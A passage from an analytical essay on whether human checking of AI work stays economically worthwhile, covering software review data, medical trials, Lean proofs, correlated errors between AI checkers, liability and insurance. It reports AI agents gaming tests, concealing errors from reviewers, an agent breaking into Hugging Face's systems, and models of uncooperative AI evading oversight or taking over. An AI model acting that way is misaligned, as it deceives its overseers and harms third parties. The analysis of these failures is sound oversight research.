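According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted AI, but their data don't include outages. One engineer they interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the employer began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. This is a single anecdote from 21 interviews, but anyone who argues that competition removes checks has to allow for the possibility that failures lead firms to add them.

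At the company that moved review to AI, the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But by April 2026, estimated bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but don't rule out problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

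In 2025 Faros AI, another analytics firm, reported on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises the figures. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review took 91% longer, but bug counts rose only 9%. If Faros counted bugs and pull requests on the same basis, recorded bugs per pull request fell by about 45%, even though the average pull request was two and a half times as large. This doesn't show that AI made code safer, because heavy users may differ from other teams in many ways. The summary's closest measure to outages is organisations' change failure rate, the share of releases that cause trouble in live use. It reports no measurable improvement in that rate but does not report whether it got worse.

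Code submitted for review may have become worse. In 470 open-source pull requests, CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI and 6.45 in those written by people alone. The worst tenth of the AI-assisted requests had at least 26 issues each, and the worst tenth of the others had at least 12.3. Again, the company has a product to sell, but Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. If worse code is coming in and bug reports aren't rising, reviewers and tests are probably catching many of the extra problems, which would mean the checks are still worth paying for.

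Bug reports may also have held steady because of the kind of work firms gave to AI. In discussing an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish suggested that many firms were using AI for low-risk work such as maintenance and bug backlogs. Mistakes in that work may do little damage or go unreported. If firms later use the same tools on payment systems, with the same light review, their record with low-risk work won't reliably predict the results.

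Many firms also lack the information they need to decide how much checking is worthwhile. According to Kerner, only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that escape into live products, while 30% said their organisations track how much AI they use. A firm that doesn't track escaped defects can see what it saves by reviewing less, but can't tell how many more defects get through as a result.

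Even good defect counts would reveal little about rare disasters. If lighter review doubled a firm's yearly chance of a disastrous failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the expected number of such failures across 655 firms would rise from about 0.7 a year to 1.3. One more failure in a year could easily be chance, so a study the size of Chen and Stratton's would probably miss the change.

### Two cases from medicine

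In a Swedish breast-screening trial, people did less checking and the results improved. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. In the randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results showed a 44% cut in reading work. That is about 112 readings per 100 scans, down from 200.

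Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *The Lancet*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though the difference was not statistically significant.

For most scans, the trial replaced the second radiologist with AI, but at least one person still read every scan. It therefore supports cutting duplicate human checks, but it didn't test removing people altogether. The researchers also followed the women after screening, so they could count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed and find out whether cutting human reading did harm. Most software firms don't measure the errors their checks miss.

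A pilot scheme in Utah reduces human checking in planned stages. In October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The change from approval to later review matters as much as the change to a sample, because a patient may already have used the wrong treatment by the time the physician notices.

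This resembles Hendrycks's story, in which people relax their oversight after a run of good results, but here the state has approved the schedule and some checking continues. The first stages can rule out only fairly common errors. If a physician who misses nothing finds no mistakes in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases the limit is about 0.6%. Physicians have to catch rarer errors, and any later decline in the AI's performance, through the weekly sample. If they checked 20 cases a week and one prescription in 200 were wrong, they would find a mistake about once every ten weeks on average. That may be acceptable for acne, where the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake, but the same schedule would be much harder to justify for drugs that can kill.

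## Can AI check AI well enough?

Firms could stop paying people to check AI's work and have AI check all of it instead. In the earlier example of $1,000 errors, a $20 check that catches 80% of them stops paying for itself once the AI's error rate falls below 2.5%. If an AI reviewer caught the same 80% for 20 cents, that threshold would be 100 times lower, at 0.025%. People who expect checking to last because it becomes cheap are relying on a price drop like this and on the AI reviewer still catching 80% of errors.

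### When checking is easier than doing the work

Confirming an answer can take much less effort than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", and they accept that people can safely use AI for such work without understanding how it reaches its answers.

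Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic rules of logic. The laborious part used to be formalisation, which means translating an ordinary proof into code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

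Formalisation can now follow discovery almost immediately. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, dates the proof to 18 October and its formalisation in Lean to the next day. People took longer to understand the work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

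Formal checking also finds real mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal proof.

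For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model found the arguments and then wrote the Lean versions. This would be a serious weakness if the model also checked the proofs, but it matters much less here because Lean checks them, and the model's misconceptions don't affect Lean's checks. Lean has had a bug, so passing its check doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, but it is far stronger evidence than a second opinion.

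### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives a short, faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would at least reject any proof of it. A statement that was accidentally too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof and nothing would look wrong.

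Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and some of the code proves useful intermediate results. But anyone who assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

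People therefore still have something to read, but much less. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At the 500 lines an hour Sumner assumed for reviewing Bun, reading all the code would take over 500 hours and reading the definitions about 11, although mathematics this abstract would surely take longer per line. Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

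The explanation that people read can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof can still be valid, but it gives no assurance about the written one. They also show that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. This is a worst-case result, so AI could still translate most texts correctly.

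Most business tasks can't be specified nearly as exactly as a theorem. A payroll program can follow exact rules, but someone has to decide whether those rules match the law. Nobody can write down precisely what makes a refund decision fair or a legal strategy good. Catalini and colleagues contrast easy verification with "shaky verification", and give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term effects. In fields like these, an AI reviewer has to use judgement, and it may fail on the same cases as the AI it is reviewing.

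### When the worker and the checker share a blind spot

Correlated errors are mistakes that the AI doing the work and the AI checking it tend to make together. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its outputs wrong. If an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.1% of all outputs are still wrong after checking. If the checker misses 80% because it has the same blind spot as the first AI, 0.8% are.

Adding checkers increases the contrast. The last column of the next table assumes that about 78% of the worker's errors are undetectable by any AI checker, and that each checker independently misses 10% of the rest.

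| Number of AI checkers | Wrong outputs released if checkers are independent | Wrong outputs released if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.78% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.778% |

Even the poor checker can be worth buying. If each error costs $1,000, catching 20% of them saves $2 per output, ten times the price of a 20-cent check. The danger is that a firm will wrongly assume its checker is independent and drop human review. Suppose each error costs $10,000, and a $20 human review would catch 80% of the errors the AI checker missed. If the firm believes that 0.1% of outputs are still wrong, human review seems to save only $8 per output. If the true figure is 0.8%, it would save $64, so the firm should have kept it.

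Catalini and colleagues represent this problem with a correlation penalty, κ. In their model, alignment decays when AI can do more work than people can afford to check, and for a given gap between the two, it decays κ times as fast if AI is used to check AI. They assume that κ is much greater than 1 but don't measure it, and their conclusion depends on its size. In the earlier example, with human effort T at 0.1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.20. If AI checking narrows the gap to 0.1, alignment rises to 0.33 when κ is 2 but falls to 0.09 when κ is 10. AI checking improves alignment in this example only if κ is below 4.

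The penalty also expresses the problem awkwardly. If AI checking appeared to close the gap completely, κ would multiply zero and alignment wouldn't decay, even if the checkers missed every important error. A miss rate, like the 80% above, is more direct, and researchers can measure it.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Different AI models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

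These percentages are not the share of errors a checker would miss. A checker that works out its own answer and compares passes an error only if it makes the same mistake. If it is wrong on half the questions the worker gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the worker's errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

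*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A firm that treated any disagreement as a warning would therefore be left with a unanimous wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, but someone would have to look at every question on which even one of the 15 models disagreed with the rest.

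Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the results from Kim and colleagues give no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

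Models choose the same wrong answers partly because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that any model might choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. A firm that wants an independent check needs to know why models make the same mistakes. Buying the checker from another company may help if the cause is shared training, but not if the task misleads every model.

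Higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more errors overall. If a better AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and its checker misses 80% of those errors, 0.08% of outputs are still wrong after checking, slightly fewer than the 0.1% from the weaker AI with the independent checker. But further AI review will mostly miss the remaining errors.

### Do AI reviewers find real defects?

AI reviewers can find serious defects that people have missed. OpenAI's *Publication* page describes an autonomous system that found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. This is strong evidence that AI review is worth having, but it doesn't show what share of the flaws the system missed, and a firm needs to know that before it drops another check.

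The AI reviewers and the test suite both missed the 19 known regressions in the Bun project, perhaps because the look-alike code misled the AI reviewers as well as the AI that wrote it. Still, 19 is a small number for a million lines of code.

An AI reviewer's accuracy also depends on what its users tell it, as Lijo found when he told his reviewer that the error rate was lower than it really was. A firm therefore can't assume that a reviewer will be as accurate in its own business as it was in a test.

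Recent data on results are less reassuring than the figures from 2025. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a March 2026 Faros AI study of 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells tools in this market. The study also covers AI use of every kind, so it can't show whether AI reviewers made things better or worse. But it weakens the case that existing checks are catching the extra errors. Osmani uses AI to sort incoming pull requests and says it has greatly changed how he spends his time.

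### Many reviewers, but nobody responsible

A reviewer may also miss a problem because nobody was assigned to look for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Catching that many would have cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

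Teams of agents sacrificed patients' safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so greater capability doesn't reliably make this problem better or worse.

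Srinivasan and colleagues then tried adding review by dedicated reviewers, by coders checking one another's work, and by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model on the sepsis task and with all but one on the news task.

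In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a harm when they found one, which may explain why single agents did better. Once the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agents' average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. These differences explained much less of the gap on the news task.

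The safety lead ran on the same model as the coders and presumably had the same blind spots. It still helped, so many of the failures must have been ones that the model could recognise when it was responsible for finding them. This is encouraging, because a firm can assign responsibility more easily than it can obtain an independent AI. The result also means that a long series of AI reviews, such as the ten stages at A Place for Mom, gives less protection than one might expect from the number of stages, unless one of them covers the whole product. The experiments used only Claude models, and a team counted as fixed when it matched a single agent, which is a lower standard than safety.

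### Can AI checkers keep pace with AI?

AI checkers will improve as AI does, but so will the systems they have to check. The research group EleutherAI has modelled this race mathematically. Its model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce successors of its own kind. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

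The share of misbehaviour that oversight covers is:

*m* / (*m* + *e*)

Here *m* is the stock of monitoring and repair methods, and *e* is the stock of ways misbehaviour can escape them. People and cooperative AI add to *m*. Uncooperative AI adds to *e*, and so does automation, because it creates more to monitor. If both stocks double, coverage stays the same, so it improves only when *m* grows faster than *e*. Finding misbehaviour limits the pool of uncooperative AI only if someone then fixes it.

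Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of AI labour and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. This share would stay just under 10% if leakage were half as common, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, uncooperative AI takes over completely.

The 25% isn't a forecast. EleutherAI acknowledges that several important inputs rest on weak evidence and that better evidence could easily overturn them. The model also treats all the misbehaviour observed today as the kind that spreads to later systems. If only a fraction of it does, the uncooperative pool stays small. Still, the model usefully corrects Catalini and colleagues' model, in which oversight depends on scarce human time. In EleutherAI's model, AI adds to the capacity for oversight, and the outcome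 could still go either way.

One of the model's predictions is that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than older audits did. EleutherAI finds this pattern in Anthropic's published reports on its models, which gives the prediction some support and means that the earlier audits missed some misbehaviour.

### Mistakes, gaming and concealment

AI checking probably catches ordinary mistakes well enough where tests or exact rules cover most of the work, and its low price makes it worth using against them almost everywhere else. Combining different methods of checking should help more than adding models, because a test suite or a proof checker can catch an error that every language model misses.

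AI checking is less useful when the AI doing the work games the measure, as StrongDM's early agents did with their tests. A second reviewer that applies the same test will pass the same bad work. Bastounis and colleagues warn of a similar problem in mathematics, where an AI changes the meaning of a text so that its Lean translation passes. One remedy is to hide the tests from the AI doing the work, and another is to state more fully what the work is for. But someone still has to know that purpose, and the AI reviewer has to judge whether the result achieves it, which brings back the problem of correlated errors.

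Deliberate concealment is the hardest case, and a reviewer's record on ordinary errors is a poor guide to how well it catches concealed ones. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of ordinary errors and 90% of concealed ones, and one error in 100 is concealed. Its overall miss rate is 10.8%, compared with 10% for a reviewer that catches both kinds equally well, so even a firm that measured this rate accurately would see almost no difference between the two. If the reviewer is a copy of the AI that did the work, it may also share whatever aim led that AI to hide something.

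According to its *Publication* page, OpenAI responds with several layers of monitoring so that people can step in before an incident grows. Layers help to the extent that they fail in different ways, as the table of checkers shows. Formal proof keeps most of its value even here, because Lean applies the same rules whatever the author's motives. But someone other than the proof's author has to confirm that it proves the right statement, and few of the tasks where concealment would do the most damage can be expressed as statements Lean can check.

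## Do liability, insurance and market prices keep checking worthwhile?

A firm that expects to pay for its AI's failures has a reason to keep checking, even if the checks are expensive and imperfect. The objection that checking will stay valuable is based on this incentive. In the earlier example, where an AI was wrong 0.5% of the time and each error did $1 million of harm, a $20 check paid for itself once the firm bore 0.5% of the harm. Courts, insurers, customers and regulators can all push a firm's share above a threshold like that. They do so fairly well for ordinary failures, where the victims know who harmed them and the firm can afford to pay, but badly for catastrophes.

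### Should the user or the developer pay?

Making someone pay for AI failures doesn't guarantee that anyone will check for them, because the person who could check may not be the one who pays. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. A professional decides whether to go ahead with something profitable that might harm other people, and an AI recommends for or against it. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, which in the model means that its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check for this. The check catches only some hallucinations, and the professional ignores any recommendation it shows to be one.

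Suppose an engineer could approve 1,000 small repairs. Each would earn $100, but one in five would do $1,000 of harm, so without advice the engineer would do better to approve none. The AI recommends 740 of them. It had reliable information about 640, which are all safe, and it guessed about the other 100, of which 20 are harmful. Checking a recommendation costs $5, and checks expose half the guesses. Checking all 740 therefore costs $3,700 and exposes 50 guesses. Dropping those 50 repairs gives up $5,000 in earnings and prevents $10,000 of harm.

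If the engineer is liable for the harm, the checks gain the engineer $5,000 and cost $3,700, so the engineer buys them. If the AI's developer is liable, acting on the checks would cost the engineer $5,000 in earnings and save the engineer nothing. The engineer wouldn't run them even if they were free, unless failures hurt the business enough in other ways. With these numbers, buying the checks would be worthwhile only if each failure cost the engineer more than $870 in lost reputation.

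De Chiara and colleagues prove the general result that making users liable gives them the right incentives both to choose projects and to supervise the AI, because they then bear all the consequences of those choices, good and bad. Making the developer liable distorts these incentives. It can even lead people to use AI too little, since a professional who expects to do no checking, and whose reputation would suffer from a failure, may avoid the AI.

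In the model, however, making users liable leaves the developer with no reason to spend money on accuracy, because users can't see how much it has spent. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour user liability only when it is critical to get users to supervise, which is no longer the case once the AI is accurate enough. If the engineer's AI had reliable information 98% of the time, each $5 check would save only about 63 cents, so it wouldn't be worth doing. Making the developer liable would then do more good, by giving it a reason to prevent the few remaining failures.

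So even under the best liability rule in this model, human checking eventually stops, and people are better off for it. That supports the prediction that checking will disappear, but not the worry that this would be harmful. But the model also shows that better AI can end supervision while supervision is still worth having, and that improving people's ability to supervise can leave the AI less accurate than it should be.

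A compromise is to make the developer liable unless the user failed to supervise the AI. De Chiara and colleagues note that this can demand a lot of the courts, which have to establish what the user did. A court could easily conclude that a user who only clicked to approve the output had supervised it.

### What lawmakers have proposed

The American proposals of late 2026 mostly target developers. They followed an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agent seems to have taken little of value, mainly the answers to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had developed the agent and set it running, so a rule that made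 developers pay would have fallen on the party best able to supervise. The conflict in the Barcelona model didn't arise here, because it occurs only when the developer and the user are different.

Porcaro thinks American law already has a suitable rule, which is strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause however careful they were, whereas the ordinary rule of negligence makes them pay only if they were careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for applying strict liability to AI developers, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite. A firm facing a negligence claim can defend itself by showing that it followed a reasonable procedure, so it has a reason to keep records of review, whether or not the review was any good. Under strict liability, those records are no defence, and the firm can reduce the damages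 it pays only by having fewer failures.

The most prominent federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. As reported, the liability clause fits a case like the Hugging Face break-in much better than ordinary bad work. If an AI gets a client's tax return wrong, the victim is a customer rather than a third party, and the firm that passed on the work unread may not have developed the AI.

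Other proposals vary in whom they would make liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for American states that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for users of advanced AI as well as its makers. Of these proposals, the senators' would do most to keep users checking AI output.

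European law has also shifted liability towards developers. De Chiara and colleagues explain that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software and AI systems. The EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have presumed that the operator of an AI was at fault for a broad range of damage. If the Barcelona model is right, the withdrawn directive was more likely than the revised one to make users supervise. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt.

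### Laws that require oversight

Governments can also require firms to oversee their AI, whether or not harm results. Unlike the savings from catching errors, a fine for skipping the check doesn't shrink as the AI improves. A legal duty could therefore keep humans checking long after a firm would otherwise have stopped. Utah's rules for AI prescriptions, for example, require physicians to review a weekly sample.

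If a firm's duty is only to show that a person approved each output, the firm will meet it as cheaply as it can. If a careful review costs $20 and a glance followed by a click costs $1, it will choose the glance and click. This would be much harder to get away with if the duty included a test of whether reviewers catch errors, perhaps using planted ones.

Oversight rules also need enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but Jahangir reports growing questions about whether the Act's safeguards are sufficient and whether regulators have the resources to enforce them. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, an AI standards centre in the Commerce Department, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Violations would carry civil penalties,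 according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Something similar may start sooner, since a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

These American measures apply to the developers of the most advanced AI, so they would do little to stop an accounting firm or a hospital from using an approved model's work without reading it.

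### What insurance does to checking

Insurance can make a firm check less. Suppose an AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, each error leads to a $10,000 claim, and a $20 check catches 80% of errors. Without insurance, the check saves the firm an average of $40 in claims, so it is worth buying. If an insurer covers 90% of every claim for a flat premium, the check saves the firm only $4, so the firm drops it. The insurer's average cost per output then rises from $9 to $45.

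An insurer that understood this would charge less to firms that check. A discount of $36 per output would pass the insurer's whole saving on to the firm and make the check worth $40 to it again. Insurance might then improve on what a firm would do alone, because an insurer with many clients sees far more failures than any one of them and can estimate error rates that would take a single firm years to measure. But the insurer has to know whether its clients' checks work, and it faces the same difficulty as an employer who can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

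Insurers' main response in 2026 has been to exclude AI losses. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing such exclusions. By November, they were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

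Many other policies don't mention AI. With no clear standard in the market, this silence could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Exclusions may not remove the uncertainty either. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad ones could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions. AI drafts marketing material and screens job applicants, so a lawyer could trace almost any loss to it. The law firm Fenwick makes a similar point about fragmented cover in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*.

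An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the whole loss, which strengthens the case for checking if the firm can afford that loss. In the example, the check again saves $40. If the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes the harm, and the firm thinks it has an even chance of getting its claims paid, the check saves $22 on average, barely enough to justify it. But a firm reacts only to an exclusion it knows about. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover, and a firm that wrongly believes it is insured will drop the check just as an insured firm would.

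Insurers may have good reason to be cautious about covering AI even if it rarely fails. They normally rely on their clients' losses being mostly independent, so that everyone's premiums can pay for the few who claim. If 1,000 clients with $1 million of cover each use the same AI model, one serious flaw in it could lead to $1 billion in claims at once. Wide use of a few models makes such simultaneous claims more likely, and makes insurance least available for the widespread failures that worry people most.

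### Customers who want a guarantee

Customers can also make a firm pay for its failures by buying only from firms that offer a guarantee. Suppose two firms sell the AI work from the last example. The careful firm spends $20 checking each output, and 0.1% of the outputs it sells contain an error. The careless firm doesn't check, and 0.5% of its outputs contain an error. If neither offers a guarantee, the careless firm can charge $20 less. If customers insist on a guarantee that pays $10,000 per error, it costs the careful firm an average of $10 per output and the careless firm $50. Checking and the guarantee together then cost the careful firm $30 per output, so it can charge $20 less than the careless firm.

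In this example, even without a law, a guarantee removes the advantage that made skipping checks the dominant strategy in the two-firm game. Customers also don't need to know how each firm checks its work, because a firm that makes more errors has to charge more. This is probably the best argument that competition itself will preserve checking, and it fits Catalini's prediction that companies able to underwrite the risks of AI will be the ones that profit.

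Some firms offer guarantees. De Chiara and colleagues discuss Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material that its AI produced. In their model, such a promise encourages people to use the AI and commits the developer to making it safer. But it also moves liability from the user to the developer, which weakens the user's reason to check, so a guarantee preserves at most the seller's checking.

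A guarantee also works only when the customer notices the error and can trace it to the AI, which is hard in fields where results appear slowly, such as corporate strategy. Customers also have little reason to demand protection for other people. A bank that buys trading software will want a guarantee against its own losses, but not against everyone else's losses in a market crash.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

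A firm can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's work, and it is the main limit on every payment described so far. If a firm worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 1% of it, however strict the law is.

The next table shows how this affects the firm's incentive to check, assuming that the AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm each year and that thorough checking would prevent 80% of such failures.

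| Harm | Largest share a $10 billion firm can pay | Average harm the checks prevent each year | Most the firm gains from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $10 billion | 100% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| $100 billion | 10% | $8 million | $800,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $80 million | $800,000 |

The firm has as much reason as society to prevent harms of up to $10 billion, but it gains nothing extra from preventing larger ones. A programme that cost $5 million a year to guard against a $1 trillion harm would be well worth it for society but would lose the firm money. Courts can't fix this by awarding higher damages, because the firm already loses everything it has.

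Even the 1% is optimistic, because lenders and other creditors would claim some of the firm's assets, and victims would have to prove what caused the harm. In the worst case, human extinction, no courts or victims would remain. The firm's owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but they share that reason with everyone else on Earth and might underestimate it.

The problem is worse for small firms. A start-up worth $10 million could pay at most 0.001% of a $1 trillion harm, so it has almost nothing extra to lose from the largest risks. If it competes with a $10 billion firm, liability puts more of the cost of caution on the larger firm. This is an argument for making large developers liable as well as users. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, in which holding only users liable is enough if users can pay for the full harm and can see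 how much manufacturers invest in safety. Otherwise, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover whatever the user can't. Limited ability to pay would weaken a large developer's reasons for caution much less than a start-up's, but a large enough harm would bankrupt the developer too.

Compulsory insurance would add to the money available to pay claims, but insurers also have limited capital, and they are already withdrawing from AI risk. Under criminal liability, which the senators favour, executives could go to prison, and that threat doesn't shrink when the firm runs out of money. The punishment is still limited, since the longest possible sentence is life in prison.

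Another remedy is to charge firms for near misses. Suppose that for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the same kind of fault causes about 1,000 small incidents. Courts could add $1 billion to the damages for each small incident. A $10 billion firm could pay that, and on average the charges would cover the full risk. This works only if small incidents happen before the catastrophe and courts can estimate how close each one came to becoming catastrophic. If a misaligned AI behaved well until nobody could stop it, there would be no near misses to charge for.

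Large charges could also make developers reluctant to look for problems. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks that are still poorly understood. A check that uncovers a dangerous tendency can become evidence in court that the developer knew about it. Society relies heavily on these developers to find the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough by itself, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate risks before harm occurs.

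### Can market prices restrain AI by themselves?

Prices might keep AI systems at useful work even if nobody checks them. In a model from the Bank for International Settlements, published on 25 November 2026, Pinter examines how far prices can do this. A firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work, *a*, and an unauthorised task, *b*, that earns it a proxy score, such as passing a performance test without writing the software that the test was meant to measure. The firm's owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

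The agent chooses the split that makes the following total as large as possible:

*m* × profit + ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

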